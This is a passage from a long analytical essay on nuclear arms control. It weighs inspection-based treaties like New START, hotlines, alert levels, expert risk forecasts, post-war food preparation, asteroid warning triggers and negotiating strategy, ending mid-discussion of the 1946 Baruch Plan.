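| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and notifications |

SALT I had a weakness like the test ban's. It capped launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and the number of warheads kept rising. START I closed that gap by counting warheads too. New START still left out stored warheads, shorter-range weapons, and some of the unusual new weapons Russia was developing.

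Inspectors were important because satellite images show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose a country has 400 missiles that each carry three warheads but could carry six. Without inspections, a cautious planner in a rival country might prepare for 2,400 warheads instead of 1,200. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile, have its nose cone removed and count the covered objects inside. If a country had put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles and inspectors checked ten at random each year, they would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one violation within a year. If only one missile in twenty had extra warheads, the chance would be 40 percent, but a breach that small would hardly change the balance between two countries with more than 1,500 warheads each.

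These treaties explain only part of the fall in the number of warheads worldwide since the 1980s. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through separate announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The end of the Cold War had also made large arsenals seem less necessary. Neither START I nor New START required its members to dismantle the warheads they removed from missiles. The treaties probably did more to assure each government that the other was also reducing its deployed forces, and to make a sudden reversal harder to hide.

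New START's inspections ended before its limits did. Inspectors stopped traveling in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never went back. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending the required data, and the United States then withheld its own. Albertson (2026) describes the treaty from that point as a "hollow shell" in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*. The limits lapsed on 5 February 2026.

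Both countries can now deploy more warheads without building any. SIPRI estimates that the United States has about 1,930 usable warheads that are not deployed and Russia has about 2,600, although many of Russia's are for shorter-range weapons. Loading them onto missiles and bombers would take time, and intelligence agencies might notice some of the work. But what each side learned from past inspections becomes less useful every year, so the risk of overestimating the other's forces will grow even if neither adds warheads.

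### Why such agreements are rare

Preparing for war costs a great deal, so rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons. They seldom do, and the usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this explanation is incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. States don't do this because inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn things that would help an enemy attack. An agreement is possible only if inspection reveals enough to catch cheating without putting the inspected state in danger.

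They set this out in a model where one state may arm in secret and the other watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let k be the cost of the effort, G the cheater's gain from succeeding instead of being caught, and S the most that the other state can offer as a reward for honesty. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, cheating does not pay if

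[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The cheater loses the reward if monitors detect the effort, and also if the effort succeeds, because the new weapons then become known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If the secret effort has a 5 percent chance of success in each period, monitors need to catch only 16 percent of unfinished efforts to deter it. They need to catch 39 percent if the chance of success is 10 percent, and 94 percent if it is 20 percent. An agreement becomes impossible if the access needed for that level of detection would reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep its side of the deal.

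Iraq after the Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of how inspections can threaten a government's safety. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also organized Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it thoroughly could have helped plotters reach him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections hadn't put Saddam at risk, Iraq could have proved its compliance and avoided the war.

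Earlier negotiations fit the same pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see battleships under construction. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because it feared revealing how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1970s, satellites made SALT I possible by letting each side count the other's missile silos.

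The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes make inspection safer. The missiles it covered were small and mobile, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. The United States first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not safely accept them at its own sites. The final arrangement was more limited, and included a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman suggest that states can also use inspectors from a neutral organization, if both sides trust it, or develop better ways to watch from outside.

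Their theory also favors limits over abolition. They point out that a country with the skill to build nuclear weapons needs closer watching under a limit of zero than under a limit of 100, because a few hidden weapons would matter much more.

The theory explains less when governments do not want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the problem of inspection arises. Politics and bargaining also seem to have mattered in the 1963 negotiations. If the Soviet Union could safely have accepted three inspections a year, it is unlikely that five would have exposed it to attack. In her later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that changes of leader and domestic unrest can sometimes make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

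### Evidence from treaties in general

There are few agreements on nuclear weapons, so a comparison with other treaties might help. Steven Hoffman and colleagues spent ten years collecting research on whether treaties achieve what their members intend. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations among 24,096 records. They concluded in their 2022 review that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and that only treaties on trade and finance had consistently produced them.

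This is a reason for caution about any new treaty, but it is weak evidence about a pact like New START. A statistical study needs many members and some way to estimate what they would have done without the treaty, but New START had two members and no comparison group. A study could also miss the effect of a treaty that stopped something from getting worse. The NPT is much easier to study statistically, and the better evidence suggests it has had a real effect.

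The finding on enforcement is more useful. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, suggest that penalties could make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Under the NPT, a member that breaks its promise risks sanctions, though rival powers can shield their allies in the Security Council. Nobody can impose much of a penalty on the United States or Russia. Limits between them depend on each side's ability to respond in kind, as trade agreements often do. If Russia had deployed 500 extra warheads, the United States could have deployed a similar number from storage.

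### Two opposite objections

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail when it matters. States need limits on their weapons because they are hostile to each other, but the same hostility keeps them from accepting any limit that would constrain them. Friendly states could easily agree to limits but don't need them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) restates Gray's case and adds that Washington is so anxious to protect the arms control process that it avoids acting on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

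There is evidence for both claims. The naval treaties between the wars collapsed after Germany and Japan turned against them, just when other countries most needed protection. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty but did not leave it until 2019. But rivals have also reached agreements while relations were bad. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Richard Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow during the Vietnam War.

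Gray's supporters could reply that neither agreement restrained much, since testing moved underground and warheads multiplied. That reply is weaker against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon signed at the same time, because the treaty kept both countries from building large missile defenses for thirty years, even though each had been developing them. A limit can serve both sides while they remain rivals. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration wanted the treaty for several reasons, including stability and military advantage.

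Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) recalls that many experts predicted the end of arms control in the mid-1980s, shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev surprised almost everyone by reaching agreements. Gray could answer that relations improved first, which made the agreements easier to reach and less necessary. But an agreement made while relations are good can still be useful after they worsen. War on the Rocks gives the example of European rules on military transparency, made at the end of the Cold War, which kept reducing risks after relations with Russia soured. Gray's claim is also hard to test if every successful agreement counts as proof that the countries did not need it.

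Richard Falk, an international lawyer who wants abolition, objects that arms control serves the states that have nuclear weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is the Enemy of Nuclear Disarmament* (Falk, 2016), he writes that arms controllers "seek to stabilize nuclearism". He argues that limits make the arsenals seem safe and responsible, so leaders feel less pressure to eliminate them. In *Arms Control & Disarmament* (Falk, 2020), he adds that fear of cheating is not the main reason governments keep nuclear weapons. In his view, they value the prestige and the power to threaten others, and parts of the government and the arms industry depend on the weapons.

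This conflicts with Coe and Vaynman's account. If they are right, better inspection should lead to more limits, but if Falk is right, governments would refuse deep cuts even if inspectors could detect every violation. Both explanations may hold, for different levels of arms reduction. The INF Treaty followed a change in how the two sides saw the risks of inspection, but no government has offered to give up its last weapons on the condition that detection technology becomes good enough.

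Falk's strongest evidence is that nuclear-armed states have accepted limits on how many weapons they have more readily than limits on how they might use them. He notes that arms controllers seldom push for promises not to use the weapons first. He supports such promises and also wants missiles taken off high alert, so he does not reject every limited measure.

Jonathan Schell made a similar attack in 2000, comparing arms control with the appeasement of the 1930s. The Arms Control Association's *The Folly of Disparaging Arms Control* (2000) replied that he had largely ignored what arms control had accomplished. Recent history also gives some reason to doubt Falk. If limits had been holding back abolition, their collapse should have helped it, but arsenals are growing and the nuclear-armed states have moved no closer to disarming. Falk could reply that the effect will take time, or that the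 same interests that block abolition also destroyed the limits.

### Numbers or inspections

Before New START expired, Vladimir Putin offered to observe its main limits for one more year, but not to resume the data exchanges or notifications. Donald Trump called the offer a good idea, but according to *Four options for arms control after New START* (Woolf, 2026), there is no sign that the two governments discussed it further. Woolf warns that such a pledge might not serve the United States if it came without monitoring or slowed the American response to China's growing arsenal. She prefers a flexible framework in which leaders from the United States, Russia and China meet regularly while experts work out practical measures to encourage restraint and reduce the risk of nuclear use.

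Albertson also doubts the value of numbers alone, but he wants a new legally binding treaty between the United States and Russia that focuses on inspections and information exchange and sets no numerical limits. He blames Moscow and Beijing for much of the decline of arms control, but also says its supporters have reduced their own influence by tying their proposals to disarmament and losing touch with defense officials. Falk, by contrast, complains that the field has accommodated the defense establishment too much.

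A treaty based on inspections would suit an American government that wants to deploy more warheads because of China. Such a government would probably reject a cap of 1,550, but it could still benefit from knowing how many warheads Russia has deployed. In the earlier example, inspections would let a planner prepare for 1,200 warheads instead of 2,400, which could save both countries money even without a limit.

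Russia might see less reason to agree to inspections without a cap on weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state accepts the danger of inspection in return for other benefits, mainly a limit on its rival's weapons. Without that limit, Russia would expose its forces to inspectors and might gain only a more accurate count of a growing American arsenal. Such a treaty may therefore be harder to negotiate than it seems, even though neither side would have to give up any warheads.

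A cap without inspections, by contrast, is easy to announce, but confidence in it would fade as each side's information became outdated. For one year the danger would have been small, because each side can still count missiles and submarines by satellite, and the United States had plenty of stored warheads to respond to a breach. Putin's offer was therefore more useful as a way to gain time for negotiations than as a lasting limit. Woolf's expert groups could begin with data exchanges, which reveal less than inspections and would show whether Russia is willing to make any cap verifiable.

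## Judging monitoring, crisis communication and preparation

Some measures can help against a catastrophe without banning or capping anything. A hotline lets leaders talk in a crisis, food planning helps survivors after a war, and telescopes give warning of an asteroid. Rivals can often agree on such measures when they agree on little else, because nobody has to give up a weapon. The first bilateral arms control agreement between Washington and Moscow set up their hotline.

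### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to communicate through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) describes how the experience persuaded both governments to support a direct link, an idea that had made no progress since 1958. The United States proposed one in December 1962, and the line opened in August 1963.

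A hotline is meant to prevent a war that would start from a misunderstanding. One side might have an accident or move its ships for a harmless reason, and the other might mistake this for the start of an attack and respond before anyone can explain.

The original hotline was a teletype link, not a red telephone. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, officials worried that leaders would depend on hurried translation if they spoke by telephone, whereas they could read a written message carefully. A message took minutes to send. The link needed little more than a few machines, encoding devices and leased circuits, so it cost almost nothing compared with the weapons.

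The best evidence that the hotline has helped comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israel fired on an American surveillance ship, the USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 people aboard. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* recounts that, as US forces raced to the scene, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were not heading for Soviet forces. A State Department text in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* says the link "has proved its worth" and cites its use to explain American fleet movements in that war. The message probably removed one reason for alarm, but nobody knows what Moscow would have done without it.

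Two days after the attack on the *Liberty*, Kosygin used the same line to make a threat, warning that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union and the United States might clash, with catastrophic results. Johnson responded by sending the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. In 1971 Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message during the war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Miller concludes that a hotline only carries messages, which can calm a crisis or inflame it. He also notes that nobody used the hotline in the tense weeks before the 1967 war.

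A hotline therefore helps most when both leaders want to avoid a war, and much less when one of them is willing to risk it. It also works only if the other side answers, and North Korea has often stopped taking South Korea's calls when relations were bad, once for almost two years. The Arms Control Association points out that neither Washington nor Moscow has released an official list of the times their hotline was used, so the known cases may give a distorted picture of it.

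### Notifications, alert levels and the cuts of 1991

On radar, a missile test can look like the start of an attack. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Giving notice requires only a few staff to send a message through risk reduction centers in the two capitals, which are separate from the leaders' hotline.

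A near miss in 1995 showed that a launch notification works only if it reaches the people watching the radar. Norway told Russia that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they realized that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The practice of sending notifications has nevertheless lasted. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement.

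Taking missiles off high alert deals with the same danger by slowing down any launch. If crews need hours or days to prepare, a false alarm will usually be over before anyone can act on it. This costs little money, but in a crisis both sides might rush to get their missiles ready again, and the side that finished first might be tempted to attack.

We can work out how dangerous the rush would have to be to cancel the benefit. Suppose false alarms have a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a launch, lower alert removes nine-tenths of that risk, and a serious crisis comes once every 20 years. Lower alert then reduces the overall risk unless the rush adds more than 1.8 percentage points to the chance of war in each crisis (0.09 × 20). If the chance of a launch is instead 0.9 percent a year, which is Barrett and colleagues' median estimate, the limit is about 16 points. People who disagree about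 the danger of false alarms can therefore reasonably disagree about alert levels.

The best precedent for lowering alert levels came on 27 September 1991, when George H. W. Bush announced that he was taking American bombers off alert, along with missiles already due for retirement. He also withdrew nearly all the short-range nuclear weapons that the United States kept with its armies overseas and on its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush was taking up ideas that Gorbachev had proposed years earlier. The Archive calls the combined result "real disarmament at lightning speed".

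These cuts addressed the danger that someone would steal a short-range weapon or use it without permission. Soviet units held thousands of these weapons, many outside Russia, and the country was breaking up after a failed coup in August. By May 1992 the weapons in the other republics were back in Russia, and there is no confirmed case of one going missing. A treaty would probably have taken years to negotiate and might have come too late.

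Bush could move first because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and his generals had little use left for nuclear artillery. The United States would have lost very little if Gorbachev had done nothing. A good test for any unilateral cut is whether the country making it would lose little if its rival did not respond. Few of today's weapons would pass, because their owners think they need them. The speed of the withdrawals also had drawbacks, since neither side could inspect the other's and Russia still has a large stock of short-range weapons.

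### What specialists expect

We can't rerun a crisis without the hotline, so we have to rely partly on expert judgment. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a Forecasting Research Institute study of 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters. The median participant spent nine hours on its two surveys. The experts gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the superforecasters gave 1 percent, which come to about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year.

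They then judged how much six policies would reduce that risk. The instructions were to count only what each policy itself would do and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the countries.

| Policy | Fall in risk, experts | Fall in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
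| "Failsafe" reviews of how each state might launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command, with a halt to risky uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the 1996 test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
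| All six | 50% | 42% | | |

The measures that participants rated highest target mistakes and misunderstandings without changing the number of weapons, but participants thought even these were unlikely to be adopted. By the experts' median estimates, the crisis network has a 15 percent chance of being adopted and would cut the risk by 25 percent if it were, so it currently lowers the expected risk by only about 4 percent. The experts thought $500 million for a nonprofit group working to get it adopted would raise the chance of adoption to 25 percent.

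A new war could also raise the risk by more than the network would lower it. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a catastrophe, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. If China invaded and the network cut the doubled risk by the full 25 percent, the risk would still be about one and a half times what it had been.

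Specialists did not rate arms limits much lower than crisis measures. Among 25 experts who considered a successor to New START, the median estimates were that it would reduce risk by 20 percent and that the United States and Russia had a 20 percent chance of signing it. Ten experts estimated that regular high-level talks between the United States and China would reduce risk by 25 percent and had a 45 percent chance of taking place. These groups are too small for the differences to mean much.

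All of these figures are opinions, and no outcomes exist to check them against. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next few months. Experts with more years in the field expected less from the policies. Hardly any participants came from eastern Europe or eastern Asia, though Russia, China and North Korea would have to join the network. Williams and colleagues admit that their list leaned towards reducing arsenals rather than strengthening them. They also caution against using the results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because wars much worse than their threshold of 10 million deaths may account for most of the value of prevention.

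### After the first explosion

Most work on nuclear danger tries to prevent any use of nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, argues for putting more money into work on what happens after one has been used. It argues that the largest wars matter most because harm grows faster than the size of the war.

Suppose the chance of nuclear use is 1 percent a year. Nine times in ten the war stays small and kills 1 million people, and one time in ten it becomes a full-scale war that kills 1 billion. The expected loss is then about 1,009,000 lives a year, and the full-scale war accounts for 99 percent of it. Halving the chance of nuclear use would save 504,500 lives a year. Halving the chance of escalation would save 499,500, almost as many.

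If the two goals are worth about the same, a donor should prefer the one where less has been tried, because the easiest improvements there are probably still available. Founders Pledge finds that philanthropists have severely neglected work on escalation and on ending a nuclear war, possibly for ideological reasons. A donor who hopes for abolition may well feel that planning to contain a nuclear war makes one more acceptable. Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues as a whole is also small, at about $30 million a year by the guide's estimate since the MacArthur Foundation withdrew.

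Neglect alone is a weak argument, because people may neglect a problem because nobody can solve it. The guide accepts that we often do not know what would work best and have no way to find out, and that nobody knows whether leaders could control escalation. Governments also spend heavily on command systems meant to survive an attack, so neglect by charities does not mean nobody is working on the problem. The example gives a reason to pay for research, but the case for any particular project has to rest on the findings.

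Thomas Schelling, whom Miller quotes, pointed out that a war stays limited only if both sides understand the limits, and that they must also talk to stop it. But the first hotline ran between the Pentagon and the Kremlin, two of the most likely targets in a large war. Christian Ruhl, who researches nuclear risk at Founders Pledge, discussed with 80,000 Hours how enemies could de-escalate once a nuclear war had disabled their usual communication links. The crisis network in the forecasting study would partly address this problem, since its designers want it to keep working after physical damage and cyberattacks.

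Preparation can also reduce deaths from famine if smoke ruins several harvests. Storing a year's basic food for 8 billion people would cost about $1.5 trillion, at 50 cents per person per day. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce suggested in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014) that people could instead switch quickly to food that needs little sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood or bacteria grown on natural gas. Preparation would then consist of research, pilot plants and plans for sharing food, and most of the spending would come only after a disaster.

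Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance of a nuclear war that would starve 2 billion people if the higher soot estimates are right, and that those estimates have a one in ten chance of being right. A plan that saved a tenth of those people would prevent an average of 20,000 deaths a year, worth $200 billion a year at $10 million a life. Research and planning would cost a tiny fraction of that. It is doubtful that the plan would save a tenth, because it would need working factories, transport and governments after a nuclear war. It could still be useful after a huge volcanic eruption, which would do less damage to all three.

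Scouras's worry applies to all such preparation, since leaders may be more willing to risk a war they expect to survive. In the 1970s some American strategists, including Paul Nitze, thought the Soviet Union's shelter program might make its leaders confident enough to threaten war.

The effect on leaders would have to be large to cancel the benefit. If preparation saves a tenth of those who would have died, expected deaths still fall unless war becomes at least 11 percent more likely. If it saves half, war would have to become twice as likely. A bigger effect is plausible for a measure that protects only one side, such as shelters in a country that is also building missile defenses. It is hard to believe that a president would start a nuclear war because Brazil or Nigeria had a plan to feed its people. Plans for limiting a war fall in between, since a leader who believes he can stop at one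 explosion may be more willing to order it.

### Triggers for asteroids

The search for near-Earth asteroids is the best example of a response that grows with the evidence. In 1998 NASA began a survey to find at least 90 percent of those a kilometer or more across, large enough to do damage worldwide. It reached that goal around 2010, slightly late. By then Congress had asked it to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids over 140 meters by 2020, and NASA missed that deadline by a wide margin.

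An asteroid survey can lower the estimated risk of an impact by showing which asteroids are harmless. Suppose an asteroid a kilometer wide hits the Earth once every 500,000 years on average, so the chance in any century is 1 in 5,000. If astronomers find 90 percent of these asteroids and see that none will hit in the next hundred years, only the undiscovered 10 percent could, and the chance falls to 1 in 50,000. If they had found one on course to hit, they would probably have had decades to deflect it.

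Most newly discovered asteroids are smaller, and for these the space agencies have agreed in advance what to do at each level of danger.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| More than a 1% chance of impact, size over about 10 meters | Formal warning, which the United Nations passes on to governments |
| More than a 1% chance, size over about 50 meters | Space agencies start to consider missions |
| More than a 10% chance | Planning on the ground in places that might be hit |
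| Chance falls back below 1% | All-clear |

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers, issues the warnings. A separate body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, has the trigger for space missions, as reported in Xataka On's *The Probability of an Impact From Asteroid 2024 YR4 Has Increased*. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* gives the 10 percent trigger.

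The system got a real test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had reported an asteroid, 2024 YR4, probably 40 to 90 meters wide, on 27 December 2024. On 29 January the network published a warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which gave a 1.3 percent chance of impact. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia, and the blast could have done damage up to 50 kilometers away. The network said the probability might climb to a couple of tens of percent by April but would more likely fall below 1 percent.

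The chance of impact did climb at first, and peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. The European Space Agency's estimate that day was 2.8 percent, which it called a record for any asteroid larger than 30 meters. Three days later the chance was below 1 percent, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) on 24 February put it at 0.004 percent, or 1 in 26,000.

The rise did not mean the earlier figures were wrong. In a simplified example, the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a line a million kilometers long that crosses the Earth on the day in question. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 percent. Once the line shrinks enough that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing. Detlef Koschny, who chairs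 the mission planning group, explained this to Scientific American while the odds were still rising.

If the calculations are sound, about 1 in 77 asteroids with a 1.3 percent chance of impact will hit, and the other 76 will be false alarms. That many false alarms is acceptable for warnings, which cost little. But a 1.3 percent chance would be a poor reason to launch a spacecraft, so expensive steps are put off until there is better evidence.

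Waiting also reduces the time left to respond. After April 2025 the asteroid would be too faint to see until June 2028, only four and a half years before the possible impact. According to ESA, if the odds had still been above 1 percent in April, the mission planning group would have advised the United Nations and might have begun comparing ways to deflect the asteroid by spacecraft. A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response, even if that means starting some missions that prove unnecessary.

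### A danger with an owner

A government is harder to monitor than an asteroid. An asteroid's position is public and unaffected by monitoring, and centers in the United States and Europe calculated similar odds that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. A government that is building a bomb or preparing an attack can hide the evidence, and if it knows what would trigger a response, it can stop just short of that point. Suppose other states agree to impose sanctions once a country has enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The country can then openly collect nine-tenths of that amount and wait, which leaves the others very little time to respond if it decides to finish.

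Nuclear forecasters also disagree about the probabilities on which a trigger would depend. In March 2022, eight people with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill a person in London within the next month. The Carnegie Endowment reports that their answers ran from 0.02 percent down to 0.000000005 percent, so the highest was 4 million times the lowest. Under a rule that told Londoners to leave at a risk of one in a million, the decision would have depended on which forecaster's estimate was used.

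Even a correct warning can increase the danger. Announcing a 10 percent chance of nuclear war might lead both sides to ready their missiles, whereas a warning about an asteroid doesn't make an impact more likely. Governments also usually resist any response aimed at their own weapons, while few people would object to deflecting an asteroid on its way to Earth.

Governments can still copy part of the system by tying triggers to things they can observe rather than to a probability. International inspectors already do this when they look for the loss of a set amount of plutonium. Two rivals could agree that whenever either sends an unusual number of missile submarines to sea, it will explain why over the hotline within a few hours. The response should be easy and calming, like a call or a visit by observers, because some alarms will be false and a threat could turn a false alarm into a real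 crisis.

### Five kinds of response compared

The table applies the five tests for a prohibition to each kind of response, using the 2017 ban treaty as the example of a prohibition and New START as the example of a limit. Preparation and asteroid monitoring do best where a rival's consent would be hard to get, because a country can begin either one alone. But neither makes a nuclear war less likely, so they cannot replace measures that do.

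| Response | Risk removed if it works as intended | Do the states that matter take part? | Would others notice a breach in time? | Cost and new risks | What remains if a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Nearly all | None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined | Unclear, as members have not settled how to verify disarmament | Very low for current members; possible wars and rearmament if the armed states joined | A disarmed state would need time to rebuild |
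| Limits with inspection | Some, but stored warheads escape the limits | Yes, when both sides gain | Yes, for breaches large enough to matter | Moderate; inspections can expose secrets | Old information that loses value every year |
| Crisis measures | Part of the risk of war by mistake | Often, even between enemies | At once if nobody answers a hotline; less surely for alert levels | Very low for hotlines and notices; a possible rush to re-alert missiles | Equipment that works only if both sides use it |
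| Preparation | Some of the deaths, but none of the probability | Each country can act alone | There is usually no promise to break | Low for planning, high for stockpiles; leaders may take more risks | Each country's own plans and supplies |
| Monitoring with triggers | None directly, but it gives time to act | Yes for asteroids; seldom for secret weapons | Yes for asteroids, since many observatories can check; often not for weapons | Low; false alarms, and warnings that can worsen a crisis | Other countries' telescopes, satellites and records |

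## Avoiding a demand for everything that yields nothing

Rivals have often agreed on hotlines and launch notices while disagreeing about almost everything else. Some critics of abolition argue that demanding much more puts even modest steps at risk. Stated strictly, their claim is that demanding a complete solution can prevent a partial one that was otherwise available. To test this on a failed negotiation, we need to know whether a smaller deal was available and whether the larger demand prevented it.

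### Draper's charge against Schell

The historian Theodore Draper made a well-known version of the charge in his July 1982 review of Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* for The New York Review of Books. Schell wanted states to give up their sovereignty and their nuclear and conventional weapons, and said the task was to reinvent the world. Draper answered that if preventing nuclear war required that, humanity's chances were close to nil. He called the prescription "a disguised counsel of despair" and said utopians describe a feast to starving people who never get to eat it.

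Draper thought Schell had abandoned the struggle against nuclear war in the world as it is, but he did not name any agreement that Schell's demand had blocked, so his criticism is weaker than the claim that demanding everything yields nothing. Draper favored one smaller treaty, a ban on all nuclear tests, which he thought states could agree on without the trade-offs and loopholes of other nuclear negotiations. He expected little from other agreements. He dismissed a promise not to use nuclear weapons first as empty, and he thought arms talks mostly recorded the progress of the arms race. He mainly advised each nuclear power to work out how many weapons it needed to deter an attack, and stop there. He cited Jimmy Carter's remark that a single Poseidon submarine, with less than 2 percent of American nuclear forces, could destroy every large and medium-sized Soviet city.

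A country can follow that advice without a rival's consent, which is an advantage. But Draper was too pessimistic about negotiation. He wrote that nobody would negotiate himself "out of superiority", but five years later the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 medium-range missiles while the United States destroyed 846.

### How a large demand can lose a smaller deal

A demand for everything can yield nothing through linkage, in which negotiators refuse to settle any measure until they have settled all of them. Suppose two countries are discussing five measures, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of agreement. If they treat the measures separately, they will agree on 3.5 of them on average. If they insist on all or nothing, they have a 0.7^5, or 17 percent, chance of success, and the average falls to 0.84.

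Linking measures can also make a deal possible. If one measure gives the United States a gain of 5 and Russia a loss of 3, and another does the reverse, the losing country would reject either measure alone, but each country gains 2 from the pair. A package makes sense when each side's gain from one measure makes up for its loss from another, but it does harm when it holds back measures that both sides would have accepted separately.

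A government may also make a demand because it expects a refusal. In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued that American and Soviet plans combined popular proposals with at least one term the other side could not accept, which they called the "joker". The side that refused then appeared to oppose disarmament altogether. A Cold War analysis published by the Nautilus Institute (2012) also describes both sides doing this. An insincere demand often means that no deal was available, because the government making it did not want one.

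Finally, a government can let a working agreement lapse in the hope of a better one. Suppose the existing agreement prevents an average of 5,000 deaths a year and a better one would prevent 8,000. Even if the replacement could start at once, the government should let the old one lapse only if it has more than a 62.5 percent chance of getting the new one (5,000 / 8,000). If the replacement is certain but takes two years, the old agreement would have prevented an average of 10,000 deaths in that time. The better agreement prevents 3,000 more deaths a year, so it would take more than three years to make up for them.

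Holding out is not always a mistake, because accepting a small deal might reduce the pressure for a large one. Let s be the share of the risk that the small deal removes and b the share that the large one removes. Let q be the chance of getting the large deal by holding out, and r the chance of still getting it after taking the small one. Holding out is better when

q × b > s + r × (b − s).

If the small deal removes 10 percent of the risk, the large one removes 90 percent, and r is 2 percent, then q has to be about 13 percent. On these figures, people who reject arms control because they think it makes abolition less likely would have to believe that rejecting it makes abolition more than six times as likely.

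### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and its officials had already drafted several plans for putting atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the plans changed. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed that countries share scientific information and then accept inspection, after which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous plants. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would have a great advantage if the system collapsed.

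The financier Bernard Baruch presented the official American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added automatic punishment for violations, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. He also wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, so it could have learned Soviet secrets in the early stages and then stopped before giving up any bombs.

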